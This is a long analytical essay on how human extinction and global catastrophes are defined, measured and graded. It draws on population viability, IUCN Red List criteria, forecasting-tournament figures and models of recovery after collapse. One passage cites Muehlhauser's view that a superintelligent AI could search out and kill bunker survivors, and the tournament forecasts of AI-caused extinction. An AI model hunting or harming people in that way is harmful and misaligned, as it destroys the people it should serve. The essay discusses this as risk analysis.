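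Suppose a pathogen made everyone on Earth permanently sterile in 2030 without harming them in any other way. More than 8 billion people would be alive the next day, and a billion or more, all over seventy, might still be alive in 2100. The last person would die some time after that, but unless somebody found a cure, extinction would have been inevitable from 2030.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's description of extinction partly covers such cases. A catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everybody and leave the remaining humans "unable to sustain themselves or reproduce". By this standard, a few elderly survivors on an island would not prevent extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard: "An estimated low chance of survival is not itself extinction." I think the stricter standard is better for dating extinction, because estimates of survival change and sometimes prove wrong.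 The moment that matters for deciding what to prevent is when survival became impossible or very unlikely.

Low birth rates could also end the species without killing anyone. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective*, project extinction in 2394 if the decline in births continues. For the population to fall from 8.2 billion to one by then, in about 13 generations, each generation would have to be about 17 percent as large as the one before, which means roughly 0.36 children per woman. South Korea's recent rate, among the lowest in the world, is about twice that. At a steady 1.4 children per woman, the population would take about a thousand years to fall to 5,000. The projected date therefore depends on births falling much further and nobody reversing the trend for centuries.

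On a person-affecting view, a decline that everyone freely chose would not be a catastrophe. Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

People who knew they were among the last might also suffer in ways that survivors of other disasters do not, which Torres calls the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". They couldn't comfort themselves, as people often do in hard times, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. David Benatar thinks humanity should die out by ceasing to have children, but he accepts that the final generation's lives could be so miserable that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline more gradual. All of this harm would occur before humanity counted as extinct.

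### How small a population can last

A shrinking human population must become unlikely to last at some size above zero. In conservation biology, the minimum viable population is the smallest one that has a given chance of lasting for a given time. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer proposed a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but said that both numbers could be chosen differently. A lower chance or a shorter period gives a smaller minimum.

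The best-known rule of thumb is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested in 1980. It concerns the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of having offspring, that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. After *t* generations, the fraction of variation left is about

(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent of its genetic variation per generation, a rate that animal breeders had found tolerable in the short run. It loses nearly 10 percent over ten generations and 63 percent over a hundred. Franklin's larger number, 500, is meant for the long run, because he estimated that at about that size new mutations replace variation as quickly as chance removes it.

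In wild animals, the effective size is often a tenth to a fifth of the head count, because some individuals are too young or too old to breed and others have far more offspring than average. A population might therefore need 2,500 to 5,000 individuals to have an effective size of 500.

Critics have proposed higher numbers. Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook argued in 2014 for 100 and 1,000, because they thought 50 too small to prevent harm from inbreeding over even five generations. Russell Lande had earlier suggested 5,000 for the long run, because most new mutations are harmful and so don't help a population adapt. Defenders answer that Franklin offered a guide to genetic risk and never meant that smaller populations are hopeless. Hunters reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps a few dozen animals in the nineteenth century, and there are now more than 200,000. A population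 far above the threshold can also die out for non-genetic reasons. The Norse settlements in Greenland had about 2,000 people and disappeared in the fifteenth century, although some inhabitants may have sailed away.

Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for humans, which is too wide to be very useful. Most of the detailed estimates come from people planning space settlements, who were estimating different things.

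- **98 people.** Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a planet of the star Proxima Centauri. Their crew follows strict rules about who may have children with whom and how many, and the ship keeps working throughout.
- **110 people.** Jean-Marc Salotti calculated how many settlers on Mars could do all the work needed to stay alive if supplies from Earth stopped. The limit is hours of labour, and the answer depends on how well people share tools and tasks.
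- **40,000 people.** Cameron Smith recommended this for a voyage of only about five generations, after finding that 14,000 to 44,000 screened founders, with a suitable balance of ages and sexes, would stay in good genetic health. He considered crews of a few hundred far too small.

Marin and Beluffi's voyage is about 40 times as long as Smith's, but Smith's needs about 400 times as many people. Most of the difference in the number of people comes from what can go wrong in each model and how tightly reproduction is controlled.

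Survivors of a catastrophe would be an unselected group, including children, old people and the sick, and might not know of one another. If 5,000 people survived, spread evenly over the ice-free land, each would have an area about the size of Sicily. Scattering could also improve the chance that some of them last. If the survivors form 100 isolated groups of 50, each with a 5 percent chance of lasting, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one group lasts is over 99 percent. If the same crop failure threatens all of them, that chance could be close to 5 percent. The number of survivors alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and it is an even weaker guide to whether they could rebuild a civilisation.

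### The Red List

Even conservationists use "extinction" in several senses, as a World Economic Forum article on wildlife (2016) notes, but they classify species on a severity scale that ends in extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) applies this scale in its Red List of Threatened Species, whose numerical criteria have been in use for more than three decades (*Three decades of classifying threatened species*, 2026). Version 3.1 of the criteria dates from 2000, and IUCN (2012) is its second edition.

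The scale runs from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct in the Wild to Extinct. Other labels cover species that have not been assessed or have too little data. Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered are the threatened categories. Assessors test a species against five criteria, lettered A to E, and place it in the highest category that any one of them supports. Criteria A, D and E are simpler to apply to humans than B and C, which cover small geographic ranges and small populations in decline.

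| Category | A: population reduction | D: mature individuals | E: probability of extinction in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 80% | Fewer than 50 | At least 50% in 10 years or three generations |
| Endangered | At least 50% | Fewer than 250 | At least 20% in 20 years or five generations |
| Vulnerable | At least 30% | Fewer than 1,000 | At least 10% in 100 years |

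Criterion A measures the reduction over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. If the reduction is in the past and its causes are reversible, understood and no longer active, the thresholds rise to 90, 70 and 50 percent. Under criterion E, assessors also use the longer of the two periods, but look no more than 100 years ahead. The *Red List Guidelines* (2025) explain how to estimate a reduction from patchy data and how to tell it from an ordinary fluctuation.

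IUCN assessed *Homo sapiens* as Least Concern in 2008. Suppose a war and the famine after it killed 80 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive, leaving 1.64 billion. Three human generations are about 85 years, and the world had about 2.3 billion people 85 years ago, so the population would be down by only 29 percent over that period, just short of the threshold for Vulnerable. But assessors may also use a period that includes both past and future. If they started just before the war and expected no recovery within three generations, the reduction would be 80 percent and humans would be Critically Endangered, even though more people would be alive than in 1900. On the same basis, a war that killed 5 billion people would make humans Endangered, with 3.2 billion left.

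A gradual decline could have the same result. If women averaged 1.2 children and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be 57 percent as large as the last once the age structure had settled. After three generations the population would have fallen by 81 percent. Assessors who could foresee this would have to list humans as Critically Endangered, even though 1.5 billion people would remain.

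(All these figures assume that the number of people able to have children, which is what the criteria count, falls in step with the total.)

The list would put those 1.5 billion people in the same category as a species with 49 mature individuals. That makes sense because the list is meant to warn of extinction early enough for people to prevent it, and a fast decline is a warning sign. It doesn't rank species by how close they are to zero or measure how much value has been lost. Its thresholds, if applied to human disasters, would also leave out the loss of a tenth of humanity, since a one-time loss of 10 percent is far below the threshold for Vulnerable.

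IUCN lists a species as Extinct, the top category on its scale, only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. This normally requires exhaustive surveys of the species' known and expected habitat at the right times of day and year. If the last individual has probably died but some doubt remains, the species stays in Critically Endangered with the tag "Possibly Extinct". No human could ever complete such a survey for humans and declare the species Extinct, because the surveyor would still be alive. Settlers on Mars might survey the Earth and find nobody left, but IUCN's rules would then class humans as Extinct in the Wild, which covers species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation, or as populations well outside their past range, while Greaves would say that humanity had survived.

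### How forecasters defined extinction

Forecasters need a question with a definite answer by a definite date. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about disasters up to 2100. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they split existential catastrophe into "extinction risk" and "catastrophic risk". A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, and *The Extinction Tournament* stresses that some people could still be alive.

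The median forecasts for 2100 in this table, both for all causes and for AI alone, come from a 2022 tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the all-cause forecasts.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% |
| AI experts, AI alone | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, AI alone | 2.13% | 0.38% |

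If we treat the medians as one person's forecasts and assume that extinction would also involve a catastrophe, the experts expected about 30 percent of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about 11 percent. The two groups disagreed about how severe a catastrophe would be as well as how likely one was. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 5 of 157 forecasters put the risk of extinction at exactly zero, which means they saw no possibility of fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

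*The Extinction Tournament* notes that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over decades, so it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under its time limit. A disaster that left 7 billion people alive and one that left 6,000 would both count as catastrophes but not as extinction. Karger uses "existential" more loosely than Bostrom and Ord, who would not normally apply it to the death of a tenth of humanity.

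The figure of 5,000 is at the upper end of the head count that the 50/500 rule suggests. As a definition of extinction, it can misclassify both populations that could recover and populations that could not. Four thousand people in a well-stocked refuge would count as extinct, even if their descendants repopulated the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its several thousand members, so it could have caused extinction under the tournament's rules while those members survived. In the sterilisation case, humanity would not count as extinct in 2100, because a billion old people would still be alive, even though there would be no children.

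With the cut-off, nobody has to prove that the last person has died. Rewarding forecasters is still a problem, since nobody can collect a prize after extinction. For distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it tests agreement, and a whole group can agree on a wrong answer.

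These figures are hard to update from later surveys. The median American's 5 percent in Coleman and colleagues' study is close to the experts' 6 percent, but the two figures don't share a definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An outcome could be that bad without any fall in population.

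Torres says that estimates of the probability of extinction this century can range from roughly 16 to 30 percent, citing Ord and the tournament. But Ord's one in six is his estimate for all existential catastrophes, and the tournament's experts gave 6 percent for extinction. If IUCN accepted such forecasts in place of the quantitative analysis it asks for, a probability of 16 percent would make humans Vulnerable on the Red List, and 30 percent would make us Endangered. The experts' 6 percent covers the period to 2100. Over a full century at the same annual rate, it becomes about 7.6 percent, which is below the 10 percent that criterion E requires for Vulnerable.

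## How does the chance of recovery change with the size of a catastrophe?

People who care only about the existential threshold still have a reason to grade the disasters below it, because nobody knows which ones humanity would recover from. After a famine that killed a billion people, civilisation might rebuild or it might decline permanently. If the chance of permanent decline is 2 percent, then on their view that risk alone makes the famine 2 percent as bad as an existential catastrophe. A larger famine would presumably carry a higher chance. Whether lesser disasters deserve much of their attention depends on how quickly that chance rises with the size of the disaster.

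### A threshold in an uncertain place

The worst catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum summarises a 2020 paper in which he treats the probability of existential catastrophe as the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity. For a nuclear war, analysts therefore need to estimate both how likely the war is and how likely it is to be that severe. In the symbols that Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, uses for catastrophe thresholds in general, S(X) is the severity of event X and Sₜ is the threshold:

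P(existential catastrophe from X) = P(X) × P(S(X) > Sₜ)

The last term is the share of the event's severity distribution that lies above the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 90 on some index of severity, and an expert's estimates for a war follow a bell curve centred on 40. About 0.6 percent of the curve lies above the threshold if the standard deviation is 20, and 4.8 percent if it is 30. An expert with the wider curve expects the same severity on average, but should think the war nearly eight times as likely to be an existential catastrophe.

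Baum uses this reasoning to argue that great uncertainty about climate change strengthens the case for treating it as a global catastrophic risk. The argument holds only if the average is below the threshold. If the curve were centred on 100, the same widening would lower the share above 90 from 69 to 63 percent.

Baum also objects to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which he reads as excluding any event that leaves even a tiny possibility of a good future. Ord observes that people could survive the heat in some coastal and high-altitude places even after 20 °C of warming, and finds it hard to see how heat stress could be an existential risk. Baum agrees that people might survive there, or in air-conditioned domes, but says they also might not, and that a risk analysis should count that possibility. His point about heat stress is fair, but he reads Ord's definition too strictly,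 since Ord does count a catastrophe as existential when a remote chance of recovery remains.

The position of the threshold is uncertain too. If we knew that humanity would always recover from losing less than 90 percent of its people and never from losing more, the chance of permanent loss would jump from 0 to 100 percent at 90 percent. If we instead thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 percent, the chance would rise steadily over that range.

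| Share of humanity killed | Chance of permanent loss, threshold known to be 90% | Chance of permanent loss, threshold between 50% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 40% |
| 89% | 0% | 78% |
| 91% | 100% | 82% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% |

Humanity either recovers from a catastrophe or doesn't. But when we don't know what death toll would prevent recovery, the expected loss rises smoothly with the death toll, so killing 91 percent of people is only slightly worse in expectation than killing 89 percent. To find the total risk of permanent loss from a war, we would multiply the probability of each death toll by the chance of permanent loss at that toll, and add up the results.

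The real curve could be much steeper than this invented one. If the threshold almost certainly lies above 99.99 percent mortality, nearly every disaster with survivors has a negligible chance of causing permanent loss, and a single line between existential and lesser catastrophes is good enough.

### Two levels and two strategies

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) argued that lesser catastrophes are likely enough to cause permanent loss that they matter. He wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In his terms, a level 1 event is a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic, and a level 2 event is a chain that ends in human extinction. People with a "level 2 focus" work almost exclusively on extinction, while people with a "dual focus" work on both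 levels. Beckstead accepts for the sake of argument that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, so the two groups disagree only about the facts.

He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an example of a level 2 focus. Muehlhauser thought that enough people could survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus in stocked bunkers to preserve the species, but that a superintelligent AI could look for the survivors and kill them.

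Beckstead replies that, with the possible exception of AI, level 1 events are far more likely than level 2 events, so they could add as much to existential risk even if only a small share of them cause permanent loss. If level 1 events are 100 times as likely, the share needed is 1 percent. Beckstead gives no figures, but guesses that the two levels' total risks are in "the same rough ballpark".

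Forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggest a ratio well below 100. On the superforecasters' medians, catastrophes short of extinction were about eight times as likely as extinction, so the two would contribute equally to the risk of permanent loss if one in eight of the lesser catastrophes led to it. On the experts' medians, the share would have to be 43 percent. These forecasts include AI, which Beckstead sets aside, and leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, so his ratio would be higher. Still, if only 1 percent of lesser catastrophes led to permanent loss, direct extinction would contribute more than 12 times as much to the risk on the superforecasters' figures.

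Beckstead thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he describes several ways it could fail. Innovative science depends on fairly few places and on skills that researchers pass on in person. A catastrophe that hit those places could stall research for decades or end it. During a long stall, humanity might use up its fossil fuels before finding substitutes, or a second disaster might strike while it was weak.

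Humanity could also lose most of its future even if it regained its technology. If a catastrophe left authoritarian states stronger and the world more violent, people might develop advanced AI or redesign the climate under much worse conditions than today's. Turchin and Denkenberger share this worry.

A catastrophe could also do some good by serving as a warning, or by delaying dangerous technologies until people were wise enough to handle them. Beckstead doubts that warnings carry over from one danger to another. People cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for pandemic preparation, but not when arguing for nuclear disarmament. He also thinks it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, so delay would help less than it seems. He admits that he can't formally justify his overall judgement.

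### Multiplying the guesses

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) suggest in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* that any global catastrophe has at least a 0.01 probability of causing human extinction, and estimate that a collapse of civilisation has a 0.1 probability of becoming an existential catastrophe. They use "collapse" to mean a drastic fall in population in which the surviving groups lose contact and have to rebuild from scratch. They offer these numbers partly to support a colour-coded scale.

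Suppose the next century has a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe short of collapse, a 1 percent chance of collapse and a 0.1 percent chance of direct extinction, and only one of these can happen. With Turchin and Denkenberger's guesses, each event adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, for a total of 0.3 percent. The top row of the table shows this case. The other rows use different guesses but keep the same probabilities for the three events.

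| Guess for a global catastrophe | Guess for collapse | Risk from global catastrophe | Risk from collapse | Risk from direct extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With a guess of 0.05 for a global catastrophe, the least severe events account for 71 percent of the existential risk. With the guesses in the bottom row, direct extinction accounts for 90 percent, and focusing on level 2 looks sensible. The totals also don't show how much worse one event is than another. With the original guesses, preventing one collapse is worth as much as preventing ten global catastrophes, even though both kinds of event contribute the same total risk.

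Turchin and Denkenberger give general reasons for the 0.01. The worst outcomes of a complex disaster may be more likely than they look, and one catastrophe could coincide with another or set it off. They also cite Luke Oman, who studies nuclear winter and put the chance that smoke from a very large nuclear war would cause human extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their minimum is 100 to 1,000 times higher, so nearly all of the 0.01 has to come from later events.

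Those later events include collapse, so the worked example may count some of the danger twice. Its three outcomes have a combined probability of 11.1 percent. Collapse and direct extinction contribute an existential risk of 0.2 percent, which is about 1.8 percent of that total. If the minimum of 0.01 is an average over every catastrophe of at least that size, it would be met even if the catastrophes that stop short of collapse, which have a probability of 10 percent, carried no existential risk.

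In the article Baum was answering, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox put the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, which would make the probability of existential catastrophe in this example 1.1 percent rather than 0.3 percent. In their reply to Baum, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), they point out that people use "existential catastrophe" both as a value judgement and as a neutral description. A neutral threshold at collapse is easier to apply, but it includes collapses from which humanity recovers completely.

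### Past disasters

Few past disasters were the right size to inform estimates of recovery. In the figures Beckstead collects, the Black Death killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's population, while the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most 5 percent. Humanity recovered from all four. But even if each had carried a 50 percent chance of permanent decline, humanity would have had about a 6 percent chance of recovering every time, so the record doesn't rule out a fairly high risk of such a decline.

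The Black Death and the Second World War were not very good tests of recovery. The Black Death came before the rapid progress of the last few centuries, so it had less to interrupt. Some historians think it helped bring about the industrial revolution, because workers became scarce and the survivors inherited more wealth. The Second World War killed a much smaller share of people, and Beckstead notes that it could have ended with a worse side in control.

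Regional collapses are much more common than worldwide ones. Many of the societies involved never recovered, but humanity did because other societies carried on. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no such societies left. The historical record is even less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, because nobody would be alive to study a past in which humanity had died out. Turchin and Denkenberger cite work on this bias, known as the anthropic shadow, which makes extinction look rarer than it is.

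### Would the survivors die out?

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* has the most detailed estimates on this question. She asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation if food, water, power and government failed almost everywhere for more than six months. She assesses three cases, then guesses the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not.

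| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a worse but temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | Not included | Chance passes 50% |

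She is optimistic partly because of what she calls the grace period, the one to ten years during which food in shops and stores could keep some survivors alive while they learned to farm and fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and in the mildest case she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and supplies to carry on.

She contrasts this with European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition had more than 100 trained, well-equipped men, but they slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did.

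Rodriguez also calculates the chance that scattered groups of survivors would all die out. If 8 million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 percent, and with eight groups of a million it would be 92 percent. Extinction looks more likely with larger groups only because the calculation gives every group the same 99 percent chance of dying out, regardless of size. She doesn't believe that a group of a million would be so likely to leave no survivors.

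Rodriguez says the result depends on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If there were also a 5 percent chance that a worldwide harvest failure would kill every group, the chance of extinction with 800 groups would rise from 0.03 percent to 5 percent.

She calls the study a first step and says she spent only five to ten hours on the part about living without modern food, water and power. But if she is roughly right, the risk of direct extinction stays low until at least 99.99 percent of people are dead, then rises very steeply. That would favour a level 2 focus if extinction were the only danger. The case for a dual focus depends mainly on the risk that survivors never rebuild, or that they build something worse.

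### Could they rebuild?

Rodriguez wrote about rebuilding in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later posted with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She thinks agriculture would return quickly if the climate allowed, because people in several separate regions invented it after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Ancient Rome and Song China may have come close to one, which would suggest that industry is likely to appear eventually, or they may have lacked something rare that Britain had. Her rough guess is that the right conditions would take 10,000 years to appear after agriculture, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

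Survivors would have advantages that the first industrialists lacked, because they could salvage metal, copy existing machines and learn from surviving books. There are about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, of which 900,000 are in countries without nuclear weapons. Around 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries. But people have lost useful skills even with examples in front of them. Builders mostly forgot how to make concrete and didn't relearn it until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Much of medicine and science also depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from books.

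People have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to mine, but a lot remains near the surface. One open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to do so many times.

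Putting this together, she estimates that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years. She then assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, and puts the odds of recovering a technological civilisation between 97 and 99.99 percent. (By this method, a wait of 33,000 years actually gives about 96 percent.)

These odds leave out much of the danger because the calculation is based on the assumption that survivors will eventually rebuild unless a natural disaster kills them first. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation, in which survivors never rebuild, is somewhat more likely than she once did, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse, is also fairly optimistic. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video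 summary of MacAskill's discussion of collapse, he says that extinction after collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely.

### More than one collapse

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates this cycle over 1,000 years for ten imagined futures. Each civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it restarts with some fraction of the original stock.

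In the future called "Living with the Land", the stock is 600 units and people use 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. Civilisation is then inactive for 100 years and restarts with a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years. This cycle repeats, so with these baseline values civilisation is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, or about 38 percent, which matches the lowest result across the ten futures. If it restarted with 35 percent of the stock each time, it would be active for 576 years.

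The fraction that survivors recover and the speed at which they use resources had the most consistent effect on the results. This follows from how the model works. Blanco and colleagues say they did not base the values for different kinds of government on observation. For instance, they describe "Living with the Land" as a low-impact society but give it the fastest depletion rate of all ten. Civilisation always comes back after the delay, so the simulation can't show how likely recovery is.

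The forum writer Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that we should estimate how likely civilisation is to reach the stars, allowing for any number of collapses on the way, rather than how likely it is to recover. Arepo points out that people use "recovery" for anything from restoring industry to regaining the ability to settle space. Whether a setback is "unrecoverable" is also a matter of probability, so in Arepo's view a sharp division between recoverable and unrecoverable states makes little sense.

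*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, from the same series, describes three Markov chains for doing this. Each gives the probability of moving from each state of civilisation to the others. The states include preindustrial society, industrial society, a "time of perils" with weapons that could destroy civilisation, settlement of several planets, and finally settlement of other star systems, which Arepo treats as secure.

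In the simplest version, every civilisation has the same prospects as the last. Let *a* be its chance of reaching the stars without collapsing, *c* its chance of collapsing, and *ρ* the chance that survivors return to the time of perils. The overall chance of success is then

P = a + cρP, or P = a/(1 − cρ)

With *a* at 50 percent, *c* at 40 percent and *ρ* at 90 percent, P is 78 percent. Just after a collapse, P is 90 percent of that, or 70 percent. Extinction would reduce it to zero, so a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction, which is also what Turchin and Denkenberger guessed.

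In the second version, prospects can get worse with each collapse, because people use up the most accessible fuel, metals and phosphorus. If a rebuilt civilisation had only a 40 percent chance of reaching the stars, the overall chance today would be 64 percent, falling to 36 percent after a collapse. The collapse would be 44 percent as bad as extinction, even though the survivors were 90 percent likely to rebuild. A pandemic that left resources intact might do much less lasting harm than a nuclear war that killed as many people but destroyed those resources.

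A reader of *fruit picking as an existential risk*, which makes a similar argument, distinguished the effect of depleted resources, which make rebuilding harder, from that of repeated danger, which lowers the chance of success even if rebuilding is easy. If each of N dangerous periods carries a risk r, the chance of getting through them all is (1 − r)ᴺ. With a 10 percent risk in each of seven periods, that chance is 48 percent.

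Arepo's third version models the time of perils year by year, so it can include events as small as a recession. If a depression set progress back ten years and the risk of a major collapse was 0.2 percent a year, the depression would raise the chance of collapse by about 2 percentage points. If collapse made success 20 percent less likely, the depression would reduce the expected value of the future by 0.4 percent, and 250 such depressions would be as bad as one extinction. This assumes that the danger depends on how many years pass. If the danger comes from inventing particular weapons, a depression might only postpone it.

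In *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo turns these models into calculators and gives an early estimate as an example. It puts the chance of reaching the stars at 52 percent today, 27 percent after a fall to an industrial state without modern weapons, and 23 percent after a fall to a preindustrial one. The preindustrial fall lowers the chance by 29 percentage points, so it is 56 percent as bad as extinction, which would lower it by all 52. Arepo says the inputs are guesses and invites readers to enter their own, which means setting about 65 parameters in the full version.

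The calculators assign negligible value to any future in which humanity never reaches the stars, so MacAskill's happy civilisation that stays in the solar system would score about the same as extinction. Arepo had criticised the term "existential catastrophe" partly because it could apply to a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies, but the calculators' simplifying assumption implies the same judgement. The calculators also leave out how well off people would be in the futures they count as successes.

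### Choosing without a reliable estimate

No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, and modelling can't supply the missing observations. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe putting numbers on such risks as speculative in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Models can show what follows from a set of guesses, or that two people disagree about fuel rather than ethics, but they can't show that the chance of permanent loss after a global catastrophe is 0.01 rather than 0.001 or 0.05.

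Baum advises that analysts need these numbers only when knowing them would change a decision. If a measure reduces risk and has no drawbacks, people should adopt it whatever the exact figure. For example, emergency food that doesn't depend on sunlight would save lives after a large eruption and could keep scattered groups alive after a much worse disaster.

Sometimes the choice between programmes depends on how likely a global catastrophe is to lead to permanent loss. In the earlier example, the chance of a global catastrophe short of collapse is 10 percent and the chance of direct extinction is 0.1 percent. One programme would build refuges that halve the chance of direct extinction, which lowers existential risk by 0.05 percentage points. Another, at the same cost, would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. If 1 percent of those catastrophes lead to permanent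 loss, the second programme lowers existential risk by only 0.02 points, so the refuges are better. If 5 percent do, it lowers the risk by 0.1 points and is twice as good as the refuges. The programmes are equally good at 2.5 percent, and the evidence on recovery is far too weak to show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

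## Which severity scales and thresholds have been proposed or adopted?

Nobody can observe a disaster's effect on the far future, so people usually grade disasters by something easier to see, such as deaths, the condition of society or how far the damage spreads. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and report that definitions of both terms still vary. The scales vary even more, because some grade severity alone, while others combine it with likelihood.

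### Counting the dead

Jithamala Caldera and Chan Wirasinghe, engineers at the University of Calgary, proposed a universal severity classification for natural disasters in 2022. It covers events from lightning strikes to supervolcanoes and runs from 0, for no impact, to 10, for worldwide devastation. An earlier scale from the same group uses deaths alone. Level 1 covers 1 to 9 deaths, and the minimum rises tenfold with each level, so level 7 starts at a million deaths and level 10 at a billion.

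A scale like this works well with poor data. For example, all but the highest estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza put it at level 8. Each step up the scale also represents the same proportional increase in deaths, so a disaster three levels above another is roughly a thousand times as deadly.

The scale is much worse at distinguishing between disasters near extinction. The Calgary group labelled level 10 "partial or full extinction", but a famine that killed one person in eight would reach it. So would both of Parfit's wars, one killing 99 percent of people and the other killing everyone. Extra levels would hardly help separate the two wars, because their death tolls are almost the same.

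Counting survivors would separate these cases. With 8.2 billion people alive today, a disaster that killed 90 percent of them would leave 820 million survivors, one that killed 99 percent would leave 82 million, and one that killed 99.99 percent would leave 820,000. Rodriguez thinks the risk of extinction rises steeply only below 820,000 survivors, so the differences that matter most for extinction are between disasters with almost the same death toll.

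*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues on the worst outcomes of climate change, uses shares of the population instead of absolute numbers. It defines global decimation risk as the probability of losing at least 10 percent of humanity, and global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25 percent. Both definitions also require severe disruption of critical global systems, such as the food supply, within years or decades. The paper treats human extinction as a separate term and gives no death toll for it.

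Today, 25 percent of humanity is 2.05 billion people. A nuclear war that killed 1.5 billion would therefore count as a decimation but not a catastrophe, although its death toll would be 150 times the threshold under the standard that defines a catastrophe as 10 million deaths. The Black Death is hard to classify because Beckstead's range for its death toll includes 25 percent and the fourteenth-century world had few global systems to disrupt.

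### Cascio's seven classes

In January 2007 the futurist Jamais Cascio, tired of loose talk about the end of the world, proposed what he called "an Apocalypse Richter Scale of sorts", in a note that Boing Boing (2007) published. It has seven classes:

- Class 0: A disaster destroys whole regional civilisations and kills millions to hundreds of millions of people, but much of humanity lives as before.
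- Class 1: Several billion people die and civilisation falls to a much lower technological level.
- Class 2: Global civilisation is gone. A few million people at most remain, in isolated places, and more of them die than are born.
- Class 3: Everyone dies. Class 3a covers causes that spare most other species, and class 3b covers causes that don't.
- Class 4: Most of the living world dies too.
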